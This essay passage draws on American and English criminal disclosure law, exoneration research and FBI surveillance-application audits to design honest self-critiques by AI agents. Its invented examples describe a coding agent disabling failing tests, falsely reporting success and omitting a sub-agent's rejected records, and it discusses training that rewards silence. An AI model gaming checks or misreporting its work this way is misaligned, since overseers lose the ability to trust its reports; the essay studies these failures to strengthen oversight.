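England and Wales add a useful document, the schedule of unused material. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, a disclosure officer, usually a member of the police, lists and describes each relevant item that the prosecution does not plan to use as evidence. The prosecutor must hand over any item that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defence. The defence also receives the schedule, but not the separate list of sensitive items. Once the defence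 has set out its case, it can ask for particular items and apply to a judge if the prosecutor refuses.

The defence can see from the schedule what exists, and the schedule also records the decision to hold something back. But it is only useful if its descriptions are honest and specific. A reader would know what to ask for from "Database log, 4,100 lines, includes rejected records", but not from "miscellaneous output".

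### Instructions for a self-critique

These rules translate into instructions that an overseer can give to a model almost word for word.

| Legal rule | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| *Brady* | Report a fault even if it was an honest mistake. |
| *Giglio* and *Kyles* | Search the logs and the work of every sub-agent. Do not rely on what is still in your context. |
| *Bagley*, on incomplete answers | Answer each question separately with what you found, "searched, found nothing" or "not searched". |
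| *Kyles*, on weighing items together | Where several small faults point to the same problem, say so. |
| Rule 3.8(d) | Report everything unfavourable before the decision, with enough detail for someone to check it. |
| English schedule | List every record you examined, every record you did not examine, and anything you left out, with the reason. |
| *Napue* and *Glossip* | Reread your earlier statements. Quote each false one and correct it. |

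The instruction to search logs matters most after long tasks, because an agent that has worked for hours may no longer have its early steps in context. It also requires the overseer to keep the logs and give the model access to them. The ABA places a similar duty on supervisors, who must make sure favourable information reaches the lawyer responsible for disclosing it.

Reporting everything produces false alarms and trivial complaints, as it did with CriticGPT, and Blackmun's worry about an impossible burden applies here to the reader. The model should therefore list every fault in order of importance, with the one it considers worst first and the trivial ones grouped at the end. The overseer should still read to the end, because a model that judges its own faults too mildly will also rank them too low.

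### One log, five adverse events

Suppose that the coding agent from the opening example has moved a program to a new server. The details here are invented. Its final report states that all tests pass and that it has copied every customer record. The engineer must now decide whether to put the program into service, and the logs contain five adverse events:

1. Three payment tests failed. The agent decided that they were out of date and switched them off.
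2. A sub-agent's log shows that the new database rejected 340 customer records. The sub-agent told the main agent only that copying had finished, and the main agent never opened the log.
3. The agent guessed the new server's time zone.
4. A trial run of the billing program produced one warning about timestamps in the wrong order, and the agent carried on.
5. The agent left some temporary files on the new server, where they take up a little space.

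The guessed time zone and the timestamp warning each look minor, but together they suggest that invoices issued around midnight may have the wrong date. The table shows what an honest and competent agent would report under each rule. The column for the importance test covers an agent that considers one event at a time and does not search, the approach *Kyles* rejected.

| Event | Importance test, one event at a time | *Kyles* | Rule 3.8(d) | *Napue* |
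|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Records rejected | No | Yes | No | Once the agent reads the log |
| 3. Time zone guessed | No | Yes, with event 4 | Yes | No |
| 4. Timestamp warning | No | Yes, with event 3 | Yes | No |
| 5. Temporary files left | No | No | Yes | No |

Under the importance test, the agent discloses only one event in five, and even that depends on how it views its own conduct. If it still believes the payment tests were out of date, it may predict that the engineer would not care about them and leave them out as well. Rule 3.8(d) removes that excuse but does not cover the rejected records, because the main agent does not know about them. *Kyles* requires the agent to search, so it finds the records and must disclose them. The search also shows that part of the final report was false, so the agent must correct it.

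The English schedule lists records, not events, so it has no such column. If the agent had not read the sub-agent's log, the schedule would still show that the log existed and that nobody had examined it. The engineer would not learn about the 340 customers from that entry, but would know to check the log.

With all the instructions in place, the critique would report all five events. It would begin with the rejected records and the disabled tests, then describe the time zone and the warning as one probable billing fault, and mention the temporary files last. A good entry for the tests would read: "I reported that all tests pass. That was false. Three payment tests failed, and I switched them off at 14:12." The engineer can check each part of that entry against the log.

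### Where the comparison fails

A prosecutor discloses evidence to an opponent, who usually has a lawyer whose job is to make the most of it. The ABA can leave the defence to judge the value of a weak witness because the defence has every reason to consider it carefully. But a self-critique often goes to an engineer who is short of time and wants the work finished. Rules that produce a full list of disclosures will achieve little unless someone has the time and motive to use it. When no opponent will examine the critique, its writer may need a duty more like the one advocates owe to a court.

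Prosecutors can also face sanctions. The ABA cites several disciplinary cases, including that of Michael Nifong, a North Carolina prosecutor who withheld DNA results. It adds that disciplinary bodies rarely act when the meaning of the rule is in doubt. For a model, any penalty has to come through its training or fall on the people who deploy it. The remedy of a new trial is easier to adapt to a model because it does not depend on blame. If the overseer discovers an important omission, they can cancel the decision that relied on the critique and review the work again.

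Outsiders who keep looking for undisclosed evidence also help enforce the legal duty. Bagley found the witnesses' contracts more than two years after his trial, through a freedom of information request. A customer who suspects that a developer's published self-critique left something out usually has no similar right to see the logs.

The greatest difference is that a prosecutor is not the accused, while a model that criticises itself is in some ways closer to a defendant. The law lets defendants stay silent, partly because it seems cruel to make people choose between convicting themselves, lying and being punished for refusing to answer. This reason applies to a model only if punishment can harm it, which is an open question. Another reason is that the state should have to prove its case without forcing the accused to help, which protects citizens from a powerful government. This second reason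 is weak when a company examines the work of its own software.

A third reason for the right to silence is that people under pressure sometimes confess to things they did not do, and this one does apply to AI models. A model that learns that overseers want admissions may invent some. An overseer can reasonably refuse a model the right to silence, but should require it to cite the log entry that supports each admission.

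## Learn from how disclosure duties fail in practice

American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to disclose evidence favourable to the defence since 1963, but nobody knows how often they break it, because researchers can study only the failures that come to light. These are discovered mainly through appeals and through exonerations, in which the authorities clear a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence.

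### What researchers have counted

*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2020) examined the first 2,400 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations, an archive of known American exonerations since 1989. Officials had concealed evidence that favoured the defendant in 44% of them, which made concealment the most common form of misconduct. The share was 61% in murder cases and 27% in child sexual abuse cases. In four-fifths of the concealment cases, some of the hidden evidence would have undermined a prosecution witness, for instance by revealing a deal over the witness's own charges.

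Gross and colleagues counted concealed evidence whether or not a court would have called it material. They said they could not have applied the materiality test consistently.

Courts do have to apply it, and *Material Indifference* (Ridolfi, Joslyn and Fries, 2014) measures how often it excuses a prosecutor. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published the study with the VERITAS Initiative at Santa Clara University's law school. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,497 from more than 5,000 federal rulings that mentioned *Brady v. Maryland* from August 2007 to July 2012. In 620 of these, the court decided whether the prosecution had broken the *Brady* rule.

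| Court's conclusion | Rulings |
|---|---|
| The government had not withheld the information | 292 |
| The information did not favour the defendant | 98 |
| The information was not material | 208 |
| The government violated *Brady* | 22 |

Many of these claims had little support, but in 145 rulings prosecutors had favourable information and never disclosed it. Courts found a violation in only 21 of those rulings and ruled for the prosecution in the other 124, or 86%. In another 65 rulings, prosecutors disclosed favourable information late, usually during the trial, and courts found a violation in only one.

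The 86% figure does not show that courts were wrong 86% of the time, since some favourable evidence is trivial. Nearly three-quarters of the 620 rulings concerned habeas petitions, which are late challenges to a conviction, and federal judges deciding these petitions must give state courts considerable deference. More than half the people making the claims had no lawyer.

Ridolfi and colleagues argue that courts apply the test arbitrarily, comparing the cases of two Alaska politicians, Peter Kott and Victor Kohring. Bill Allen, an oil industry executive, testified against both. Prosecutors had not disclosed an investigation of Allen for sexual misconduct with minors, or evidence that he had tried to persuade the minors to lie about it. A trial judge upheld Kott's conviction because the judge thought the jury already knew enough about Allen's reasons to please the government. An appeals court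 reversed Kohring's because it thought the undisclosed information might have changed a juror's mind. The appeals court later overturned Kott's conviction too, which weakens the contrast. The study did not follow rulings after the ones it sampled.

*The Brady Database*, a more recent study by Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher, found a similar success rate in a different sample. It analysed more than 800 claims from state and federal courts, which recognised a violation in 10%. Claimants who won had waited ten years on average.

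### Why the known failures are an unusual sample

The 44% figure doesn't measure how often officials conceal evidence in criminal cases, and it could be too high or too low even for wrongful convictions. Concealed evidence gives an investigator something to find and a court a reason to reopen the case, so it probably makes exoneration more likely, which would make the figure too high. But some exonerated people never learn what else was in the file, so the figure could also miss some concealment.

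Exonerations are also a skewed sample, because some cases get more attention than others. Gross and colleagues think the high rate of misconduct in murder cases partly reflects the greater effort people put into reinvestigating them. At least 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, but 80% of the exonerations followed a trial. We therefore learn little from these studies about the ordinary defendant who pleads guilty without knowing what evidence the prosecution has.

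Appeals reveal only some disclosure failures, because a prisoner must discover the missing item, bring a claim, and persuade a judge that it mattered. A company has a similarly skewed sample if it learns that an AI system's self-critique left something out only when the omission causes an outage. It will hear about the dramatic omissions and be tempted to assume there are no others.

### The prosecution of Ted Stevens

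In July 2008, federal prosecutors charged Ted Stevens, who had represented Alaska in the U.S. Senate for about 40 years, with failing to report gifts. Most of the dispute concerned renovations to his home. He asked for a quick trial to clear his name before the November election. The jury convicted him on 27 October, and he lost his seat about a week later.

The central question at trial was whether Stevens had intended to pay for the work. Bill Allen was again the government's main witness. According to Ridolfi and colleagues, he told prosecutors before the trial that he believed Stevens would have paid the construction bills if someone had sent them. The prosecutors withheld that statement, as well as statements by Rocky Williams, the renovation foreman, that helped the defence. They argued that Williams's grand jury testimony was not *Brady* material.

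The case collapsed only after a whistleblower came forward, even though Stevens was powerful, had capable lawyers and was tried under national attention. A new team of government lawyers reviewed the case, and in April 2009 Judge Emmet Sullivan granted the government's request to dismiss it.

Sullivan appointed Henry Schuelke, a Washington lawyer, to investigate whether the six prosecutors had committed criminal contempt, meaning defiance of a court order. Schuelke spent two years investigating and reviewed over 128,000 pages of documents, as *Subverting Brady v. Maryland and Denying a Fair Trial* recounts. His 2012 report described "systematic concealment" of significant evidence, but that phrase covered several failures. The Los Angeles Times' *Intentional misconduct in prosecution of Ted Stevens* reports that the team was inadequately supervised and never fully reviewed the evidence that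 could have helped Stevens. The Anchorage Daily News (2012) describes a team without clear leadership, rushing towards an early trial with witnesses whose stories kept changing. According to The Washington Times (2012), Schuelke concluded that two prosecutors had intentionally withheld information.

The Justice Department's internal ethics office investigated the same two prosecutors and reached a milder conclusion, that they had been reckless. The department suspended them for 40 and 15 days, but a federal employment board overturned the suspensions because the department had not followed its own procedures. The two official inquiries disagreed about intent even though both could question the people involved and read their emails. Anyone who plans to treat a model's deliberate omissions differently from its innocent ones should expect at least as much trouble telling them apart.

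Schuelke did not recommend contempt charges, because Sullivan had expected the prosecutors to hand over helpful material but had never specifically ordered them to.

### Four causes of non-disclosure

Deliberate concealment is common among the breaches that courts recognise. In *Understanding Brady Violations*, McAward (2025) studied 386 violations that courts found between 2004 and 2022. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary, *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations*, a prosecutor acting alone withheld the evidence in 49% of cases, and police were responsible in 31%. Prosecutors who broke the rule acted in bad faith 66% of the time, and police 57%. The figures on motive are less certain than the count of violations, because a court can find a *Brady* violation without deciding whether it was intentional.

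McAward also found that in 51% of the cases the evidence never reached the trial prosecutor. This overlaps with bad faith, because a detective can deliberately hide a witness statement from a prosecutor, but often people just failed to pass the evidence on. She called this an "information pipeline failure" in an interview for The Observer's *Notre Dame professor leads largest ever research on prosecutorial misconduct* (2025).

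Heavy workloads make accidental failures to disclose likely. Gershowitz (2025), in *Accidental Brady Violations*, used nearly two dozen recent cases to classify the ways prosecutors make such mistakes. He reports that prosecutors handling minor offences in Fort Worth had between 1,200 and 1,500 cases each. Even with no new cases all year, they would have less than two hours for each one. In Los Angeles, the prosecutor's office has to obtain files from nearly a hundred law enforcement agencies.

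A narrow reading of the duty to disclose can keep evidence from the defence even when everyone involved believes they are complying. The Stevens prosecutors' argument about the foreman's testimony is one example, and *Brady's Blind Spot* (Abel, 2015) gives a more systematic one. Police personnel files can contain material that would damage an officer's credibility as a witness, but in some states, laws and local rules block access to them. Abel interviewed prosecutors, police and defence lawyers, and concluded that these rules, as well as cheating, explain why so much of the material stays hidden.

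The last cause is belief in the defendant's guilt, which makes contrary evidence look weak. NACDL's *Why Do Brady Violations Happen?* describes cognitive bias as a well-known and largely unconscious cause of non-disclosure that good intentions cannot overcome. In an experiment by the legal scholar Barbara O'Brien, published in 2009 as *Prime Suspect*, volunteers read a mock police file, and some had to name their main suspect partway through. Naming a suspect was enough to make them remember and interpret the later evidence in ways that favoured their theory. The bias shrank when O'Brien also asked people to list reasons why their suspect might be innocent, but not when she asked them to name other possible suspects. The volunteers were not prosecutors and had no career at stake, so the bias is probably stronger in real prosecutors.

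Judges can rely too heavily on how guilty a defendant already seems. Garrett and Gershowitz (2026), in *The Brady Materiality Standard*, examined over 100 rulings in which courts held that withheld evidence favoured the defendant but was not material. The materiality test requires a judge to imagine the trial with the missing evidence added, but in nearly 10% of the rulings the court considered only how guilty the defendant looked on the evidence the jury had already heard. In 77% of the rulings, the missing evidence served only to damage a witness's credibility. It included more than 20 undisclosed plea deals and five cases of payments to witnesses. Garrett's earlier research on people later cleared by DNA tests found that judges had often dismissed errors at their trials as harmless because the proof of guilt seemed so strong.

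These causes can combine in one person. A Texas jury convicted Michael Morton of murdering his wife, and he spent almost 25 years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Morton's three-year-old son had told his grandmother that a "monster" attacked his mother and that his father was not at home. Neighbours had told police about a man who repeatedly parked a green van behind the house. When the trial judge asked for the investigator's notes, the sealed file he received contained neither account. Gross and colleagues' best guess is that the prosecutor, Ken Anderson, believed Morton was guilty, paid little attention to evidence against that view, and hid it because that was his regular practice and nobody had ever stopped him.

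### Why punishment deters so little

Prosecutors who commit misconduct are also rarely disciplined afterwards. Among exonerations that involved misconduct by a prosecutor, Gross and colleagues knew of some discipline in 4%, and it was usually mild. Courts or professional bodies disciplined 14 prosecutors and disbarred three of them. Two were convicted of crimes and received nominal sentences. Gross and colleagues knew of discipline in 19% of exonerations that involved misconduct by police and 47% of those that involved misconduct by forensic analysts. Employers imposed most of the penalties on analysts, and a few repeat offenders account for much of the total, so the higher rate does not mean that a typical analyst faced a credible threat.

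Garrett and colleagues also found that courts almost never referred prosecutors for professional discipline after a *Brady* violation. The Innocence Project, a legal charity, reviewed court rulings from 2004 to 2008 in five states and could find only one prosecutor whom an oversight body had disciplined, according to Truthout's *Trial and Error*.

Wrongly convicted people can rarely sue. Under *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), a prosecutor has absolute immunity from claims for damages over the conduct of a case in court, even if the misconduct was deliberate. The Supreme Court reasoned that honest prosecutors would otherwise spend their time defending lawsuits from people they had convicted, and might hesitate to bring difficult cases. That concern is serious, but immunity leaves deterrence almost entirely to professional discipline and criminal law, which are both weak deterrents.

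Suing the prosecutor's office is also difficult. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row. New Orleans prosecutors first convicted him of a carjacking, which discouraged him from testifying at his murder trial and helped them seek a death sentence. They had not disclosed a blood test proving that someone else committed the carjacking. After a second jury acquitted Thompson of the murder in 35 minutes, he sued the office for failing to train its staff and won $14 million. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out the award by five votes to four, because his case alone did not prove that the office had been deliberately indifferent to the need for training.

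### What the reforms changed

The most ambitious American reform is open-file discovery, which gives the defence access to most of the prosecution's file without a prosecutor first selecting what seems important. North Carolina adopted it in 2004 for the files of both prosecutors and police, and later required the police to hand their files to the prosecutor. Texas followed with the Michael Morton Act, which took effect in 2014 and requires prosecutors to disclose favourable evidence whether or not it is material. Before a guilty plea or trial, the two sides must also put on record a list of everything the prosecution has disclosed.

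Lawyers generally report that the change helped. In *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2016), Jenia Turner and Allison Redlich surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers in North Carolina and in Virginia, where prosecutors could then withhold much more. Defence lawyers in North Carolina received more evidence, and received it before their clients had to decide on a plea. But a survey cannot show what was missing from the files, since the defence lawyers would not have known.

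Effects on case outcomes are harder to find. *The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (Grunwald, 2017) compared court data from before and after the laws in both states and found little reliable sign that charges, pleas or sentences had changed. This does not prove that the laws failed, because a defendant might accept the same plea with better information. Grunwald also notes that many defence lawyers have too many clients to read the files. Even a lawyer with unlimited time would see only what reached the file, so *Attenuated Deterrence* (Topham, 2022) proposes an open-file policy between the police and prosecutors as well.

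Congress responded more directly to the Stevens case with the Due Process Protections Act (2020). At the first hearing that both sides' lawyers attend, a federal judge must now order the prosecution to comply with *Brady* and warn it of the consequences of disobeying. If a future investigator like Schuelke finds deliberate concealment, the prosecutors will have defied a court order. But the Act does not widen the duty or give the judge any new way to discover what is missing, and it would not have made the Stevens prosecutors read their own files.

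In 2017, the official inspectorates for the police and the prosecution service reported that England's schedules of unused material were routinely poor and that prosecutors seldom challenged them. Each case had a schedule, as the rule required, but readers often could not use it.

Jonathan Fisher, a senior barrister, reviewed the English system for the government in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025). The rules date from 1996, but a single fraud investigation can now collect millions of electronic documents. Fisher kept the basic test for disclosure and rejected giving the defence everything. He recommended closer supervision by judges in the largest cases and wider use of software, including AI, to search and sort the material under common rules.

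Such software commonly learns from a sample of documents that people have labelled as relevant or not. It then ranks the remaining documents so that reviewers can start with those most likely to be relevant. This helps with the volume of documents, and it may find items that a tired officer would miss. But if the people labelling the sample have too narrow an idea of what is relevant and overlook a certain kind of helpful evidence, the software will learn to rank that evidence low in every case file it sorts. To detect this, someone has to check a random selection of the low-ranked documents.

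### What to expect from a self-critique

Some of these failures depend on motive. Officials had hidden evidence of other official misconduct in 26% of the exonerations that Gross and colleagues studied, and a prosecutor who conceals a deal with a witness knows why the defence would want to know about it. The closest parallel is a coding agent that takes a shortcut, such as switching off a test, and leaves it out of its report because training rewarded reports of finished work. An overseer should search hardest for omissions where the model gained from the fault and where admitting it would contradict the model's earlier reports.

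Many of the others would occur in an entirely honest system. A sub-agent's log can go unread for the same reason that a detective's notes never reach the trial prosecutor. A model with little time to review 4,000 log lines will skip some of them, and a model told to report "security problems" may leave out a lost customer record without meaning to hide it. Better access to records, more time and a broader instruction might fix these omissions, but training a model to be more candid will not.

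Belief in one's own conclusion falls between the two, since it needs no intent to deceive but always biases judgment in the same direction. An agent that has just reported success is roughly in the position of O'Brien's volunteers after they had named a suspect. Her results suggest asking the agent for specific evidence that its report is wrong before asking for a general assessment. An overseer can use seeded flaws to test whether this remedy works as well on language models as on people.

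Waiting for a customer or a whistleblower to discover a breach is a weak way to enforce a disclosure duty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model loses 1 point of its training score for admitting a fault, and 10 points if someone discovers that it omitted one. If the chance of discovery is 2%, a silent model loses 0.2 points on average, so training will favour silence. The penalty would have to exceed 50 points to reverse this, and a penalty that large could also teach the model to admit to things it did not do. If the penalty stays at 10 points but the overseer checks a random 40% of critiques and catches half of the omissions in them, a silent model loses 2 points on average, so training will favour admission.

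## Require candour where nobody argues the other side

Random checks take time, and an overseer often has little more than the critique itself to go on. Judges are in a similar position in *ex parte* hearings, which only one side attends. The law then expects candour from that side, which means telling the decision-maker what it needs to know, including what hurts the speaker's own case.

### An American lawyer's duty to the court

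The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* is the state's version of the ABA's Model Rule 3.3, which sets out what a lawyer owes to a court. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct an earlier false statement if it was material. If the lawyer knows of a binding legal authority that directly contradicts the client's position, such as a ruling by the state's highest court, the lawyer must cite it when the opponent has not. The lawyer may not offer evidence they know is false. If they later learn that material evidence was false, they must correct it, even if that means revealing a client's secret to the judge. The duties to correct last until the case is over, including any appeal.

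These duties still let a lawyer stay silent about many damaging facts, because the opponent is there to raise them. When the opponent is absent, Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to tell the court all the material facts he or she knows that the court needs for an informed decision, including adverse ones. The rule's official comment gives the example of a request for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that forbids someone to do something. The judge must be fair to the absent person but, as *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains, relies entirely on the attending lawyer for the facts.

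Rule 3.3(d) is narrower than the prosecutor's Rule 3.8(d) because it covers only material facts. Like Rule 3.8(d), it covers only what the lawyer actually knows, whereas English law requires more.

### Full and frank disclosure in England

In November 1983, robbers stole gold bullion worth about £25 million from the security company Brink's Mat at Heathrow Airport. The company later traced some of the proceeds into property deals. In December 1986 it persuaded a judge, with no defendant present, to freeze assets held by nine people and companies. One was Stephen Kay, who claimed a share in the profit from a London wharf. The company did not tell the judge that Kay had apparently been frank with its insurance investigators about his connection with a solicitor who had handled the stolen money. His frankness mattered because it suggested he might not have known where the money came from.

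*Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (Court of Appeal, 1988) sets out the duty of someone who applies for an order without notice to the other side. The applicant must disclose all the material facts, and the court, not the applicant or its lawyers, decides what is material. The duty also covers facts the applicant would have found through proper inquiries. How much inquiry is proper depends on the kind of case, the harm the order could do to the absent person, and the time available.

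If the applicant leaves out a material fact, the judge can set the order aside. This removes an advantage the applicant should not have had and warns others to be careful. An innocent mistake counts in the applicant's favour but isn't decisive. The judge can also keep the order or make a new one. The Court of Appeal kept the order against Kay, holding that the omission was material but innocent and that the first judge would have made the same order if he had known the missing facts.

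Other applicants have lost their orders. In 2020 a property company, Valbonne, obtained a without-notice injunction that stopped a rival from dealing with a development site. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a second judge found serious and substantial breaches of the duty of disclosure, removed the injunction and refused to grant it again. The Court of Appeal upheld that refusal, although Valbonne argued that it had a strong claim to the property. Lewis Silkin's *High Court discharges freezing and imaging orders* (2025) reports a similar outcome in a trademark dispute.

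This remedy is stricter than the *Bagley* test for American prosecutors because an English judge can set an order aside without examining the merits, as RPC's *Full and frank disclosure means more* explains. An applicant therefore can't count on an omission making no difference.

English judges also look at how an applicant presents unfavourable material. RPC describes a ruling that an applicant does not meet the duty simply by including a damaging document in the papers. The applicant must point out the most important weaknesses and tell the court what the defendants would have wanted it to know. Harneys, a law firm, describes a case in which the judge criticised the claimants for raising only procedural points that the defendants might make and leaving out the arguments against the main parts of the claim. A self-critique can fail in the same way if it lists many small defects but doesn't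 address whether the program works as intended.

### Why an overseer is often in the judge's position

An engineer who reads an agent's critique of its own work usually hears from only one side. The people a fault would hurt, such as the customers, do not know a review is taking place. The engineer can open the agent's logs, while a judge at an ex parte hearing cannot open the applicant's files. But an engineer with time to read all the logs would have less need of the critique.

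A defendant who was absent when an English court granted an injunction can also come to court after learning of the order and point out what the applicant left out. This is how Kay's lawyers could challenge the Brink's Mat order. A self-critique often gets no such second hearing, so the closest legal comparison is a court whose orders almost never face a later challenge.

### How the FBI checks its applications for secret surveillance

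The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may watch or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers, and only the government appears before the court. To target an American, the government must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person is an agent of a foreign power. An order lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

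In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which were meant to make applications "scrupulously accurate". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes how they work:

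1. The case agent, the FBI investigator responsible for the case, sets out the evidence in a request form. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application from it.
2. The agent compiles a Woods File, which must contain a document to support every factual statement in the application. It also holds the results of certain database searches, such as whether the target has ever been an FBI informant.
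3. If the application relies on an informant, the agent asks the FBI officer who handles that informant, or another authorised official, to confirm the description of the informant's reliability.
4. The agent compares the file with the final text and signs a form to confirm that every statement is accurate and has support.
5. A supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form.
6. A manager at headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can check, and also signs.

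For a renewal, the agent must verify every repeated statement again, as well as the new ones.

### The Carter Page applications

The FBI used this process in 2016 and 2017 to obtain an order against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and to renew it three times. In December 2019 the Inspector General reported on all four applications. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* puts the total at 17 significant errors or omissions. The Justice Department concluded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause.

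Some of these failures happened because agents skipped a step. The applications relied on an informant, Christopher Steele, and overstated how far prosecutors had trusted his earlier work. The agents never got Steele's handler to approve that description, and the handler told the Inspector General that he would have refused.

The procedure did not cover a more serious problem. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted Steele's reports on several critical issues. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* found that the second and third renewals left this information out. An agent could have put Steele's reports in the Woods File, matched every sentence about them to the right page, and still sent the court a misleading application. The blog emptywheel counted at most four Woods File errors in the Page case that related to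 matters the Department later treated as material.

### The 29 other applications

The Inspector General then examined whether the Page case was unusual. His staff visited eight FBI offices and chose 29 applications that targeted Americans. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. All of the other 25 applications had apparent errors or facts without adequate support. They averaged about 20 problems each, and the worst had about 65.

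The FBI and the Justice Department had been finding similar problems for years in their own reviews. Horowitz looked at 34 reports from those reviews, which covered 42 applications and listed about 390 problems, none of them as material. But about 250 of the problems were in reports that the FBI had never sent to the Justice Department lawyers who decide whether a problem is material.

The court ordered the government to assess the 29 applications. The number of errors it acknowledged rose as its reviews went on.

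| Date of filing in 2020 | Applications assessed | Material errors, running total | Other errors, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 14 | 1 | 63 |
| 29 July | 29 | 2 | 201 |
| 28 October | 29 | 4 | 205 |

The final count was therefore 209 errors, in 27 of the 29 applications. The 2021 audit found another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the Woods File, although the FBI later found the support elsewhere. Across more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, at least 183 Woods Files were missing or incomplete.

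The Justice Department maintained that none of the 209 errors had affected a finding of probable cause. In its *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*, issued when two material errors had been counted, Demers said he was pleased with the result. The FBI pointed out that the 29 applications contained more than 6,700 factual statements, the Jacksonville Free Press reports. On the final count, about 3% of those statements were wrong or unsupported, and fewer than one in a thousand had a material error.

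That is a good record for the facts that the applications did state. The Inspector General had not judged which errors were material, so his audit does not contradict the Department's assessment. But he objected to how the FBI described the errors. Its July 2020 press statement gave misspellings and slightly wrong dates as examples, but 124 of the 201 minor errors were of other kinds, such as departures from the source document. The FBI replied that it had discussed materiality because the court had ordered it to, and that it did not tolerate errors.

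FBI offices had also judged their own mistakes too leniently. In 30 instances, they told the Inspector General that something was not an error, and Justice Department lawyers later decided it was. One office called a problem "subjective" and immaterial, but the lawyers classed it as a material omission.

### Checking statements does not find omissions

The 3% figure also leaves out any damaging facts that agents omitted from the applications, because its denominator counts only the facts they chose to include. The Inspector General's staff compared each application with its Woods File and did not search for omitted facts. The audit notes that the Woods Procedures do not address whether an application is complete.

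A self-critique can pass the same kind of check while omitting an important fact. In an invented example, a hospital's coding agent rewrites the program that reminds patients of appointments, then reviews its own work. It writes that the program sent all 5,000 test reminders, and cites the sending log, which confirms the number. A separate list of cancellations shows that 120 of those reminders were for appointments patients had already cancelled. A reviewer who looks up the source for each sentence of the critique will find nothing wrong. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start with the hospital's records and check whether the important facts in them appear in the critique.

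Checking sources can catch an omission when the cited document contains the missing fact. One of the four material errors was such an omission. An application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target did so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. A reviewer should therefore read the passage around a citation as well as the line that supports the claim.

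A strict rule about sources can even encourage omissions, because a writer who must document every statement can avoid the work by making fewer statements. A model allowed to report only what it can prove might leave out a well-founded suspicion, such as a warning it saw once and could not reproduce. The instructions should let it report suspicions as long as it labels them and explains what would confirm them.

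### What the government changed

On 17 December 2019 the surveillance court ordered the government to explain how it would make applications complete as well as accurate. The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to Court's Order* (2020) quotes the order, which covers all material information that the FBI possesses. The FBI's director had already ordered more than 40 changes.

The court also appointed an outside adviser (an *amicus curiae*) to assess the government's plan. In January 2020 the adviser found the plan insufficient and proposed more changes. The government accepted some of them, including a change to who swears that an application is true. A manager at headquarters had usually done this without detailed knowledge of the case, but from July 2021 the FBI gave the job to case agents. The adviser's independent criticism improved the procedure quickly, but the adviser was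 reviewing the reforms and did not argue against individual applications.

The reform most relevant to omissions began in May 2020, when Justice Department lawyers started checking a sample of applications for completeness. By February 2021 they had reported eight reviews over six months, covering 42 applications. Officials told the Inspector General that the reviews took a lot of time but had already proved useful. The lawyers also planned to stop warning FBI offices which applications they would check, since a warning gives an office time to repair its files.

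The FBI now also requires supervisors to confirm that the Justice Department has received all information that might reasonably cast doubt on an application. The Inspector General was not satisfied that a signature was the main evidence that a supervisor had read a Woods File, and in September 2021 he found no significant change in that process. He also recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the files, because agents and supervisors who know a case well may assume, without checking, that a statement has support.

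Congress added rules in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, which requires sworn statements of the facts in an application. It also provides for court-appointed lawyers to examine applications that target Americans and report weaknesses to the judge. These lawyers are closer to an opponent than the 2020 adviser was, because they look at individual cases. How many omissions they can find will depend on whether they see the FBI's records as well as the application.

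The 2021 audit can't show whether any of these reforms worked, because all 29 applications came before them. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge. The case for the reforms rests mainly on their design, which addresses a gap in the older procedure.

### Requirements for a self-critique

The table lists five requirements based on these lessons. The overseer needs a way to check each one, because a model's promise to be candid is worth little if nobody can verify it.

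| Requirement | What the model must provide | How the overseer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A source for each claim | The record that supports every statement, favourable or not, with suspicions labelled | Look up a random selection and read the surrounding text |
| A separate search for contrary evidence | For each favourable conclusion, the record most likely to disprove it, and what that record shows | Open some of those records, and look for obvious ones the model did not choose |
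| A signed statement of the search | The files it opened, the terms it searched for, and what it did not examine | Compare the statement with the log of the agent's commands |
| A continuing duty to correct | A revised critique whenever new information arrives | Rerun the review before each later decision that relies on it |
| An opponent for high-stakes decisions | All its records, given to an independent reviewer | Read the opponent's case before deciding |

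After drafting the critique, the model should search for contrary evidence as a separate task with its own time. In the hospital example, the agent would look for records that could show the reminders don't work, such as the list of cancellations. Following *Brink's Mat*, the search should be more thorough when a fault could do more harm. A program that calculates drug doses needs a more thorough search than one that sends reminders.

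A model cannot be charged with perjury, but its signed statement is still useful because it replaces a vague assurance with claims that a computer can test. If the agent states that it read the whole cancellation list but the command log records it opening only the first 50 lines, the overseer can tell that the statement is false without knowing what was in the list. A person at the company should also sign, to confirm that the agent had access to the necessary records and that someone made the comparison.

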